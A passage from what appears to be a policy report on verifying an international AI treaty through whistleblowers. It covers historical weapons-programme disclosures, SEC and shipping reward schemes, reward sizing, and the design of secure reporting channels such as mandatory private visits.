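Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This had less influence on the debate over invading Iraq in 2003 than the fabricated claims of another defector, known as "Curveball". Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

In August 2002 the Iranian exile group Mojahedin-e Khalq announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site at **Natanz**, which turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors visited it the following February. The plant was still unfinished when the group revealed it, although Iran later told the IAEA that it had been working on enrichment since 1985. Of the six disclosures, this was the only one that exposed a major facility before it could operate.

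The Natanz disclosure may not have involved a whistleblower. *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* refers to credible evidence that a foreign government had obtained the information and used the exiles to publish it. That government might have recruited someone at the site, but it might equally have used satellites or intercepted messages. The disclosure may therefore be a success for national intelligence rather than for reporting by staff.

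### Why the reports came so late

In all six cases, the secret work had been going on for at least ten years before an insider revealed it. Portnoy had expected staff to report violations early, because they know about the research and production that come before a state tests or deploys a weapon, which is when satellites and seismic sensors detect it. A report that took ten years would come long after a single training run had ended. It might still expose a secret programme that trains one model after another, but only after the first models were finished.

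The three Soviet insiders also all spoke between 1989 and 1992, when the Soviet state was opening up and then collapsing. None of them had gone to an outsider in the preceding decade and a half, when the state was stable. Their cases show that people in closed societies can report, contrary to the strongest form of the objection, but they are weak evidence of how often people report on a closed government that is firmly in control.

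Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel were senior officials, whereas Melman had imagined a report from any one of thousands of workers. They knew more than most of their staff and had better chances of getting abroad. Vanunu was a technician, but he too spoke only after leaving the country. Mirzayanov spoke at home and went to jail for it. A verification body could try to meet AI staff at conferences abroad, but a state with a secret project would probably stop the people on it from travelling.

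Loyalty, like fear, can keep people silent. The panel gives the example of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design Soviet nuclear weapons because he believed his country had to keep up with the United States. He spoke out about the arms race only after the two were roughly equal. Rotblat hoped scientists would develop a "loyalty to mankind" that went beyond loyalty to their country. Alibek's case suggests a more modest remedy. His superiors reassured him by claiming that the other side was cheating, and the managers of a secret AI project could tell their engineers the same. The engineers will find this harder to believe if the verification body publishes convincing evidence that the rival state is complying.

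None of the six disclosures began with a report to a treaty office set up to receive such reports. Kamel spoke to inspectors, but only after he had fled. In 2009, according to the panel, the IAEA still had no formal channel for reports from individual scientists. Like Grimes's cases, these cases therefore provide little evidence about how well a good whistleblower programme would work.

The panel also cites the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who calls routine inspections "police patrols" and reports from outside groups "fire alarms". Such reports work only if people can detect a violation, if they have more reason to report it than to keep quiet, and if inspectors have the resources and authority to tell true reports from false ones and act on the true ones. Pasechnik knew of a violation, but the Convention offered him no protection, so he had to defect. It also had no inspectors to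 follow up what he said, so two governments were left to pursue the matter privately.

### The secrets missing from the list

These six cases, like Grimes's three, exclude secrets that were never revealed. Some programmes also became public without an insider's disclosure. President F. W. de Klerk first confirmed in 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's early nuclear programme mainly after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The people who worked on these programmes had the same kind of knowledge as Vanunu or Pasechnik, but a list of famous disclosures omits them.

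A fairer test would be to check, for every secret weapons programme now known, however it was discovered, whether an insider was the first to reveal it and how long that took. This would include the programmes in South Africa and pre-war Iraq. It would still leave out programmes that nobody has discovered, so it would probably overstate the chance of exposure.

Lists of known insiders are also biased in the opposite direction, because people who report to an intelligence service often do so in secret, and the service has good reason to keep it that way. Pasechnik's defection was already affecting relations between governments before the public knew about it. Other insiders may have given warnings that quietly ended a programme or persuaded a government not to start one, and they may never be publicly identified.

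## What whistleblower rewards achieve in finance, shipping and other industries

For more than a decade, American financial regulators have run offices that pay insiders to report wrongdoing, and American courts pay sailors who report pollution that an international treaty forbids. No such office existed for reporting secret weapons programmes. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends similar rewards for people who report violations of AI rules. There is fairly good evidence that rewards bring in more reports and that these reports are useful. But the evidence comes from cases in which a government could fine a company and share the money with the whistleblower, and a state that breaks an AI agreement may never pay a fine.

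### From tip to award at the SEC

Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has had to pay people whose reports of violations lead to large penalties. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions. The person must come forward voluntarily, before investigators ask about the matter. The information must be original, meaning that it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and it must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects.

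People can report to the SEC anonymously if a lawyer submits the tip for them. The SEC learns their name only when it is about to pay them, and does not publish it. In April 2026 it awarded one person more than $50 million without identifying them or the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

After a case with large enough penalties, the SEC publishes a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award. Staff recommend a decision, the claimant can contest it, and the Commission then issues a final order. The investigation and the claim can each take years. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275. It can refuse a claim for a true tip if investigators never used it.

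An award can also be worth nothing. The SEC granted one to a whistleblower who had identified witnesses and explained complicated transactions to investigators. But the SEC had not collected any money from the violator by then, so it had nothing to share.

The SEC sets the percentage based on how important the information was and how much the person helped. It may pay more to people who first used their company's internal reporting system, and less to those who delayed unreasonably or took part in the violation. In 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. Since December 2020, it has normally awarded the maximum of 30 per cent if neither problem arises and the payment would not exceed $5 million. The money comes from a fund financed by violators' penalties, not from taxpayers or victims.

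### More tips, fewer cases

The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in fiscal year 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The table draws on the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Its penalty figures include repaid profits and exclude some exceptional sums, such as those that violators had already covered in other proceedings.

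| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Enforcement cases | Penalties ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | $600 million | 784 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 25,000 | $255 million | 583 | $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 456 | $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 348 | $0.86 billion |

The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people report. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 in 2024, according to the SEC. Excluding their tips, the total rose from fewer than 11,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 in 2025. AI may also account for some of the recent tips, as whistleblowers' lawyers say it is causing a surge (Jarvis 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

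SEC enforcement cases have fallen by more than half since 2023, which the agency's leaders describe as a deliberate choice of quality over quantity. The agency lost 17 per cent of its staff in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). It refused all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards recovered later that year, but the single payment in April made up about a third of the total.

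The SEC pays awards several years after the cases they relate to, so the full effect of the decline has probably not appeared yet. Even if whistleblowers had contributed to every case of 2026 and the SEC collected all $860 million, their awards would total between $86 million and $258 million. Someone who reports today depends on the priorities of whoever runs the agency several years from now. An AI engineer would face the same uncertainty if a reward depended on how firmly governments later chose to punish a violation.

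### Do rewards bring in better reports?

Employees are among the most important sources of information about corporate fraud, although they reveal only a minority of cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who had exposed each reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In the 2007 version of the study, employees had revealed 19 per cent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 per cent, the media and auditors 14 per cent each, and the SEC only 6 per cent. In a later count of 216 cases, employees had revealed 17 per cent, still the largest share (Whistleblower Network News, *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud*, 2010). Like the lists of exposed conspiracies and weapons programmes, the sample leaves out cases that nobody discovered.

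All of these frauds predate the SEC programme, but some employees could earn a reward under an older law, the False Claims Act. It lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15 to 25 per cent if the government takes over the case. The government pays for much of American health care, so fraud in that industry often falls under the Act. In the published study, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent of those elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

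*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) made a better comparison, between similar suits with different expected rewards. The rewards differed because some federal appeals courts had interpreted the Act in ways that increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive, while the law stayed the same elsewhere in the country. The sample was about 1,600 employees who sued between 1994 and 2012, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*.

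People filed more suits where the expected reward rose, and the suits seem to have been better. The Justice Department investigated the average allegation for 36.5 per cent longer, as the law firm Waters Kraus recounts in *Do Cash-for-Whistleblower Programs Really Work?* The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2 per cent, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 per cent. The longer investigations are weak evidence by themselves, since the department might take longer over each suit when it has more to handle. The other two increases are modest but more convincing, because the department has little reason to join a worthless case.

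*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the study, partly supports the critics. Only 30 per cent of the suits ended in a settlement, and only half of the whistleblowers had first reported the problem inside their company. But whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at badly run companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. The later version found no evidence that larger rewards discouraged internal reporting.

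Two studies of fraud suggest that whistleblower rewards can also help to prevent violations. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined claims from 1999 to 2016 on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. For four types of fraud that whistleblowers had exposed, he estimated how much less the government then spent on the treatments concerned. The savings were about ten times what the companies had paid to settle the suits, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *New Economic Study*. Heemin Lee compared companies that were subject to state laws with whistleblower rewards against companies that were not, and concluded that the rewards can help to deter fraud, as Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports.

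Four types of fraud are too few to show what an average report achieves. Medicare fraud consists of thousands of small bills, so a hospital that fears a lawsuit can stop at once, and the savings continue for years. But a state that has finished training a forbidden model still has the model after someone reports it, so most of the benefit of whistleblowing under an AI agreement would have to come from deterring states from starting.

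### Paying sailors to enforce a treaty

The closest precedent for a reward under an AI agreement comes from shipping. The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, limits how much oil ships may discharge at sea. Ships must filter their oily waste water and keep an oil record book, which officials can inspect in port. Filtering takes time and money, so some crews bypass the equipment with a "magic pipe" and falsify the book. An inspector who boards the ship weeks later may find nothing wrong, but the engine-room crew know what happened.

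MARPOL does not offer whistleblowers a reward, but the US law that puts the treaty into effect does. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships allows a court to give up to half of a fine to the people whose information led to the conviction. American courts usually cannot punish a foreign ship for discharging oil on the high seas, which is the responsibility of the state where the ship is registered. Prosecutors therefore charge companies with bringing a false record book into an American port, the equivalent of a false declaration under an AI agreement.

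In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess*, a cruise ship registered in Bermuda, discovered that his colleagues were using a "magic pipe" to discharge oily waste off the coast of England. He left the ship at Southampton and told the British maritime authorities. Two senior engineers had the pipe removed and ordered the crew to lie about it. British officials gave the US Coast Guard evidence, including photographs of the pipe and of the same spot after its removal. When the ship reached New York in September, some of the crew lied to the American inspectors too.

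The investigation found that the illegal discharges had begun in 2005. Many engineers had presumably served on the ship since then, but an engineer new to the ship exposed the practice. Princess Cruise Lines agreed in 2016 to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million. The following year a judge awarded the engineer $1 million, a small part of the total but several years' pay for a junior engineer. Awards can also go to a group. After a 2007 case against the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group, 12 crew members received $437,500 each.

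These cases show that one party to a treaty can pay foreigners for reporting violations on foreign ships, without the consent of the state where the ship is registered. However, the *Caribbean Princess* had to call at American ports and Princess had an American business to lose, whereas a data centre never has to enter another country. The nearest equivalent would be a developer that sells its services abroad or buys foreign chips. The foreign state involved could require the developer to certify that it complies with the agreement, make a false certificate a crime, and share any fine with the person who exposed it. That would give a commercial developer a reason to comply, but would not affect a government laboratory that has no business abroad.

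Shipping cases also differ in that the shipowner breaks the rules to save money, usually without its government's involvement. The engineer could leave the ship in port and report to officials who wanted to hear from him. An engineer on a secret state project may not have that opportunity.

### Why thirty whistleblowers came forward

Beri and Baker studied what motivates whistleblowers in many industries. They randomly sampled 30 cases from lists published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and 73 per cent took place in the United States. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports, and gave a range where the evidence was unclear.

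| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motives | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to career | 43–57% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The motives overlap, and only one of the 30, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, might have acted for money alone. But only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives does not show that money matters little. The sample also cannot show that rewards work, because it has no comparison group of people who knew the same things and stayed silent. Beri and Baker base their recommendation of rewards mainly on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record.

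The sample favours famous cases in which the person eventually succeeded, as the researchers acknowledge. The four people (13 per cent) who sought anonymity are almost certainly unrepresentative, because someone who reports anonymously and stays anonymous rarely becomes famous. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who both leaked classified American documents, later lost their anonymity. The figure for retaliation could be too high, because retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, or too low, because the sample leaves out people whose employers silenced them completely.

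The moral motives are harder to dismiss. Whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports similar findings from interviews with people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. The interviewees, who also had reason to present themselves as principled, most often cited integrity, justice and altruism as their motives, although all of them could hope for a large reward.

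### Who would pay if there is no fine?

Under an AI agreement, the source of the reward money would depend on who broke the rules. If a developer exceeded the cap without its government's knowledge, the government could fine the developer and give part of the fine to the person who reported the violation, much as the SEC does. An agreement could require every party to pass a law providing for this. But if the government ordered the training run, it would not fine anyone, so there would be no fine to fund a reward.

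Szilard's proposal that the accused government should pay the reward has the same weakness. A government that denies the violation will probably refuse to pay. Collecting the money beforehand would be safer. Each party could leave a deposit with a bank in a neutral country and lose part of it if the verification body confirmed a violation. Or all the parties could pay into a common fund every year, as they would to cover the cost of inspectors.

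The rival state would often be the most willing to pay, since it has the most to lose from an undetected violation. It could offer money without anyone's agreement. But its payments would look like bribes to a spy, which would worsen the whistleblower's position at home. Other governments would also have reason to doubt information that a rival had bought. A common fund avoids some of this suspicion, because the inspected state has paid into it and accepted in advance that its citizens may receive the money. The parties would have to give up any power to veto individual payments, because the accused state would use it to block rewards.

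### How large would the reward have to be?

Beri and Baker cite theoretical work by the economist Yehonatan Givati, who finds that the best reward rises with the violator's expected gain and with what the whistleblower stands to lose. Both could be very large in AI. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the fines than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, unless the fines are so large that a share in that range would be enough.

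Without a fine, the verification body would have to begin with the cost to the whistleblower. Suppose that an engineer would lose an amount *L* if their employer found out about the report, and that the chance of this is *q*. The chance that the report leads to a payment is *s*. Suppose also that the engineer would give up an amount *M* simply to do what they think is right. A person who cares only about the average outcome will report if the reward *R* satisfies:

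*R* ≥ (*qL* − *M*) / *s*

Suppose the engineer in the invented case earns $1 million a year and stands to lose ten years' pay, so that *L* is $10 million. Suppose also that *q* is 60 per cent, which is within Beri and Baker's range for retaliation, and *s* is 30 per cent. With no moral motive, the engineer would need a reward of $20 million. If the engineer would sacrifice $3 million for conscience, $10 million would be enough. Doubling the chance of payment to 60 per cent would also halve the original $20 million, so a body that pays reliably can offer much less than one that people do not trust.

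The $1 million that Szilard suggested would be worth roughly $10 million today. Even that might be too little for some AI researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure that Beri and Baker quote. The calculation also understates what cautious people would want, since most would not accept an even bet on their career. And it fails if the likely penalty is prison or death, which a larger reward cannot offset. The body would do better to spend the money on lowering *q*, for example through secure reporting channels, legal remedies for retaliation or help with moving abroad.

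It is unknown how much a reward raises a witness's chance of reporting. Dey and colleagues measured how many more suits people filed, not the share of witnesses who came forward. If a reward raised the chance that each of the 20 engineers reports from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise from 18 to 33 per cent. Rewards might also persuade staff who were vetted for loyalty, because the officials who vet them may fail to notice that someone is in debt. However, security services routinely check people's finances for this reason.

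### What the body should pay for

The SEC pays whistleblowers after a successful case, often years after the tip. A verification body could not copy that rule, because an accused state can obstruct the investigation and other governments may prefer not to announce a violation even when convinced it occurred. The reward should depend on a finding by the body's own technical staff, whether or not any government acts on it.

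Even that standard could be unfair to an honest witness, because the state might learn of the report, delete the model and move the chips before inspectors arrived. Paying in stages would make it less likely that such a witness gets nothing. The body could pay a small sum once it has confirmed specific details that an outsider could not have known, such as the location and power supply of an undeclared data centre, and the rest once it has confirmed the violation. In the *Caribbean Princess* case the company removed the pipe, but photographs showed where it had been. An engineer might be able to provide similar evidence from records of the training run, though copying them would put the engineer in more danger.

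The body would also need to keep rewards smaller than penalties. Beri and Baker point out that if the reward is larger, the violator and the whistleblower can arrange a violation together, pay the penalty and divide the profit. The SEC avoids this because it never pays more than 30 per cent of what it collects. A common fund would have no such safeguard, so a small company could stage a minor breach, accept a reprimand and share a reward of $10 million. The body should therefore keep its large payments for violations that cost the violator far more than the reward, such as a major training run over the cap, and pay little for paperwork mistakes.

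### False claims

Rotblat feared that rewards would attract false reports, and the SEC's experience partly supports his concern. The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips a year and pays a few dozen people. Beri and Baker answer that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators regularly punished companies on false information, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because they would expect punishment either way. If regulators reject nearly all false tips, the main burden is sorting them. That burden is still considerable, since by one count that Beri and Baker cite, the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips.

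False reports would do more damage under a treaty. An inspection that finds nothing still exposes the inspected state's secrets, and a rival could plant a false report to trigger one. The informant "Curveball" and his invented claims about Iraqi weapons show how much harm a false report can do when governments want to believe it. Beri and Baker's answer therefore holds only if the body tests each allegation with little effort before it asks for an inspection.

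The verification body can also discourage bad reports. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower has to bring a lawsuit, usually with a lawyer who earns nothing unless it succeeds and so has good reason to turn away weak cases. A verification body could similarly let lawyers take a share of the reward, though few would be available in a closed society. The SEC permanently bars people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. Such bans don't help much against anonymous reports or against people who can use AI to write convincing reports under new names.

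### Waiting for a larger award

When a reward grows with the offence, witnesses have some reason to delay reporting it. Crew members on ships have another reason to wait, because the United States pays its reward only for reports that lead to an American conviction. Shipowners complain that some crew members collect evidence for months and tell nobody until the ship reaches an American port.

At least 67 per cent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick enough for a fraud that lasts years, but too slow for a training run that lasts months. The SEC's penalty for unreasonable delay would not help much, because someone risking a career may think it reasonable to hesitate for six months.

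The body could set the reward by date instead. In the invented case, it might pay $20 million for a report that arrives during the run and $5 million for a later one. The later report should still earn something because it could expose the next run. Paying the first person much more than anyone who follows would add pressure, because each of the 20 engineers would have to consider that one of the other 19 might claim the money first. Competition authorities use this method against price-fixing cartels by granting full immunity only to the first company that confesses. But if the engineers all believed that somebody else had already reported, they might not bother, so later reports that confirm the first should also earn something.

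Internal reporting also causes delay. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside their organisation, and the SEC may reward them for doing so. That makes sense where an honest company can correct its own mistake, but reporting internally on a secret state project would warn the violator and identify the witness. A verification body should pay the full reward to people who come to it directly, and explain why in its publicity.

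### Paying accomplices

The people who know most about a violation have often helped to commit it. A rule against paying participants would exclude all 20 engineers in the invented case. American practice is more flexible. The SEC reduces awards for culpable whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce the award of someone who planned and started the fraud, and anyone convicted for their part in it receives nothing. In shipping cases, engine-room staff can receive awards even if they operated the magic pipe on their superiors' orders.

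A treaty reward could follow the same principle. Engineers who obeyed orders would be eligible for full payment, and the officials who conceived the violation for little or none. But a senior official such as Pasechnik or Kamel can expose an entire programme, and may want safety and immunity from prosecution more than money. The body could offer those protections even where a reward would be wrong.

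Beri and Baker also suggest limiting rewards for people such as auditors, who already have good reason to find violations. The same limit should apply to the verification body's own inspectors, who might otherwise hold back a discovery and have a friend report it for the reward.

### Money and conscience

If most whistleblowers act partly on principle, a cash reward might put some of them off. An engineer who would report a dangerous project out of conscience may not want colleagues to think money was the motive. Beri and Baker cite Niklas Wallmeier's review of laboratory experiments, which finds that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing but that the evidence conflicts on whether they displace moral motives. The rise in suits under the False Claims Act suggests that rewards attracted more whistleblowers than they put off, at least among Americans reporting fraud against their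 own government.

The balance could be different when the report goes to an international body. A government can call any whistleblower a traitor, and the accusation is more persuasive if a foreign institution has paid them $20 million. Patriotic colleagues may believe it, including some who had doubts about the project themselves.

The verification body can reduce this problem by separating compensation from reward. It could promise to cover lost salary, legal costs and, if needed, a new home for everyone who makes an honest and useful report, and offer the larger payment separately for them to claim, refuse or give away. People who act on principle would then not have to accept a reward to avoid ruin. The information would be just as valuable whether or not they claimed the reward.

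## Setting up a reporting channel that a government cannot block or watch

A reward is no use to an engineer who cannot safely contact the office that pays it. A government that has ordered a secret training run can search the engineer's phone, put cameras in the workplace and intercept letters and calls. In an appendix on whistleblower programmes, Baker and colleagues suggest that staff report in person instead, on visits that the agreement would require.

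### Why encryption is not enough

The usual tools for private communication online protect a message while it travels. TLS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. A VPN sends the traffic through another server, and Tor passes it through several computers so that none of them can see both who sent it and where it is going. Baker and colleagues point out that these tools were not designed for people under video surveillance or with compromised computers. If the state has put spying software on an engineer's laptop, the software can record a report before the laptop encrypts it.

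The state can also block the connection or record who tries to make it. If one of the 20 engineers in the invented case installs Tor, the security service can tell whom to question without reading the message. A safe channel must therefore hide whether a person has reported anything, as well as what they said.

### Visits that everyone makes

Baker and colleagues propose that the verification body secure a building near the developer's offices. The agreement would require the inspected state to send relevant staff there regularly for a brief, private conversation with an official. Most visitors would have nothing to report, so attending would not identify someone as a whistleblower.

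If most visits lasted five minutes and one lasted forty, a guard across the road would know whom to suspect, so everyone should stay for the same time, say 20 minutes, whether or not they have anything to report. The official can use part of that time to explain the rules and how to report a violation, which Scher recommends doing for researchers anyway.

The verification body must be sure that nobody is listening in. Soviet builders hid microphones in the structure of a new American embassy in Moscow, and the United States halted construction in 1985. If the body rents an office from the inspected state, that office could be bugged too, so it should bring in its own builders or at least install its own shielded rooms.

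The body would check visitors for recorders and have them leave their phones outside. Otherwise the state could order its engineers to record their visits and bring back proof that they had said nothing. A polling booth protects voters from similar demands, because they leave with nothing that could prove how they voted.

Staff also need to trust the official who interviews them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. This might reassure engineers who would not speak to an official from the rival state, as well as a government that suspects the rival of stealing secrets. The inspected state could still have bribed the official. Few people inside the office should know who said what.

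The visits also help check the staff list, because real employees who attend can report missing colleagues and impostors. Suppose the developer in the invented case had declared only 480 staff and left out the 20. Some of the 480 would probably remember the missing 20, so the official could ask every visitor which colleagues had moved to other work in the past year. One answer would be weak evidence, but several visitors might name the same people.

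The most likely failure is that everyone attends but nobody dares to report anything. One sign would be a lack of reports about minor mistakes. If 1 visit in 200 at other developers led to such a report, and the same rate applied at this developer, the chance of hearing none in 1,000 visits would be less than 1 per cent. The body should also be suspicious if the same people repeatedly miss visits because of illness or travel, or if visitors describe their work in identical phrases.

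### Checking a declaration without exposing it

Staff who check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work may have to read secrets that the state will not show to the verification body. Baker and colleagues describe a simple arrangement with an ordinary personal computer:

1. The inspected state loads the relevant declarations onto the computer, such as the code for a training run and the amount of computing that each project used.
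2. The verification body takes a cryptographic hash of the files. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a file, but from which nobody can reconstruct the contents. The body compares it with the hash of the declaration that the state has submitted elsewhere, to make sure that staff are checking the same one.
3. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.

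The body then knows that the employee has seen the real declaration, and the state knows that the body has not seen it. The state's representative also cannot see what the employee is reading, which makes intimidation harder. The employee should wait until the private visit to answer, because the representative would notice a hesitation or a "no" in that room.

The method depends on what the declaration has to contain. In the invented case, everything the developer declared is true, so the 20 engineers would find no false statement, but their own work would be missing. The body should therefore require an entry for each employee that lists the projects they worked on, the chips they used and the dates. The developer would then have to leave 20 entries blank or make up work for 20 people, each of whom could tell the body that their entry was false.

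A personal computer can hold code and records, but checking a large model would usually take a computing cluster. The arrangement also fails if the whole team lies, so the body could ask people outside the team to check the same facts. For example, the staff who allocate chips could confirm how many a project had used.

### What visitors may say

A state will not send its engineers to private meetings with foreign officials unless it can limit what they give away. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on what the programme protects. An employee could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say what inspectors should look into, but could not hand over models, data or code in digital form except through a system that keeps them confidential.

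In the invented case, an engineer could report that a run over the cap began in March and say which building it was in, roughly how many chips it used, and who ordered it. The engineer would not explain how the model works or bring a copy of its code, because inspectors need only the location and dates to begin.

A ban on copying files does not protect every secret. Scher notes that secrets about AI algorithms are often small enough to pass on in a few sentences. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing each employee to disclose only a very small amount of information. For example, the body could ask every visitor five yes-or-no questions. The answers of all 500 staff would add up to 2,500 bits, about as much as two text messages. But this limit would stop an engineer from describing a violation that the questions did not cover. As a compromise, the body could also let visitors choose from a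 short list of places, dates and types of violation.

The parties could also agree on a list of questions the body's officials may ask, publish it, and let employees complain to a joint panel if an official departs from it, for example by pressing for trade secrets. The state would then have no excuse to question employees after their visits, and the body could treat any such questioning as a breach of the agreement. This would be better than letting the state ask its staff what the officials wanted to know, because a security officer who may ask an engineer that can easily go on to ask what the engineer said.

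Public support from a head of government would also help. Scher cites a 1973 order in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. If a head of government gave a similar order about the AI agreement, managers would find it harder to call the visits disloyal. A leader who was secretly breaking the agreement could give the same order, so the order is not evidence of compliance.

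### How many visits, and how often?

The table gives the annual cost if each person makes two visits of 20 minutes.

| Who visits | People | Visits | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical staff of the developer in the invented case | 500 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Selected staff of a large supplier | 3,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| All staff of a large supplier | 100,000 | 200,000 | 66,700 |

If an official can spend 1,500 hours a year on visits, visits to the developer would take less than a quarter of one official's time. Visits to the supplier's whole staff would take about 44 officials. The body might be able to afford that for one such supplier, but there are many, so it would have to meet only a sample of their staff.

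A random sample would not work well. Suppose that 300 of the supplier's 100,000 staff know something, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it if visited. Visiting all the staff would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one report. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 9 of the 300, which would cut the chance to about 9 per cent. But if the body chose 3,000 people whose jobs involve large orders of chips, and these included 200 of the 300, the chance would be 87 per cent.

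The timing of visits matters as much as their number. If all staff visit in January and July, a developer can start a four-month training run in February and finish before anyone returns. Spreading the visits evenly over the year would prevent this but could expose a whistleblower. A single room open for eight hours a day can receive 24 people, and on average only one of them would be among the 20 who know about the secret run. If inspectors arrived at the data centre the next morning, the state could guess who had sent them.

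Short, frequent rounds would avoid both problems. With five rooms, the body could see all 500 people in just over four days and wait until the round ended to act. By then all 20 would have had the same chance to report. A round every three months would fall within any four-month run and would take about 667 hours a year, still less than half of one official's time.

The body may need to speak to a whistleblower again before the next round. To disguise this, it could recall a group of people. Choosing the others at random from all 500 would give little protection, because a group of 25 would typically include only one or two of the 20 people on the project. The whistleblower should therefore name colleagues on the project, so that the body can recall several of them too.

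### Online channels for people who are less closely watched

Baker and colleagues accept that Tor and similar tools may be good enough for people the state does not watch closely. These could include many of the builders, suppliers and accountants who would know about a hidden data centre. An accountant at a large electricity company, for example, can probably use a private phone at home without attracting attention. An online channel also costs about the same for 100,000 potential users as for 500.

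Some other verification methods would make online reporting harder. Scher suggests monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure workplaces that ban personal devices. Both would help inspectors detect forbidden research, but they would leave researchers with no private way to send a message during the working day. An agreement that includes these measures will need the visits even more.

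Anyone can write to an online channel, so the body also has to tell staff from hoaxers without asking for names. It could let each person draw a sealed code from a box during a visit and quote it in any later message. The code would show that the writer had attended a visit, but the body would not know who had drawn it. Carrying a code would not be suspicious, because every visitor would have one.

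The state could respond by blocking the channel or by creating a convincing copy of the website to trap people who try to report. The body can test for blocking by having its own staff send messages at irregular intervals from inside the country. If reports from one country suddenly stop while those from others continue, that would be another warning sign. A false website is harder to notice from outside. The body might discover one when a visitor mentions an online report that the body has no record of.

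### Intermediaries that match reports

Some people don't report because they fear being the only one. Psst, a non-profit that helps people in the technology industry raise concerns, runs an encrypted online safe where they can leave information and wait to see whether colleagues have left something similar before going further. A similar intermediary could also serve people who distrust both their government and the verification body.

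Waiting for a match makes a violation less likely to come to light, because at least two people must report it. In the invented case, if each of the 20 engineers has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 64 per cent, but the chance of two or more is only 26 per cent. To raise the chance of a match to 64 per cent, matching would have to make each engineer slightly more than twice as likely to report. Matching works even less well if the state has divided up the project so that only 5 people know about the violation, because requiring a second report then cuts the chance from 23 to 2 per cent.

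Matching makes more sense for workplace complaints, which may come down to one person's word against another's. If one engineer reports the location of a secret data centre, inspectors know where to look even if nobody else reports it. An intermediary for an AI agreement should therefore let each person choose whether to send a report at once or wait for a match.

The state could also exploit the matching by having a security officer submit an invented report about the project and wait for a real one to match it. The intermediary should therefore never introduce the writers to each other, or even tell them that a match exists, and should send matched reports straight to the verification body. If people suffer retaliation soon after a match, the state has probably infiltrated the channel. The intermediary should also be in a country where the inspected state cannot get a court order for the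 intermediary's records.

### Inspectors who stay on site

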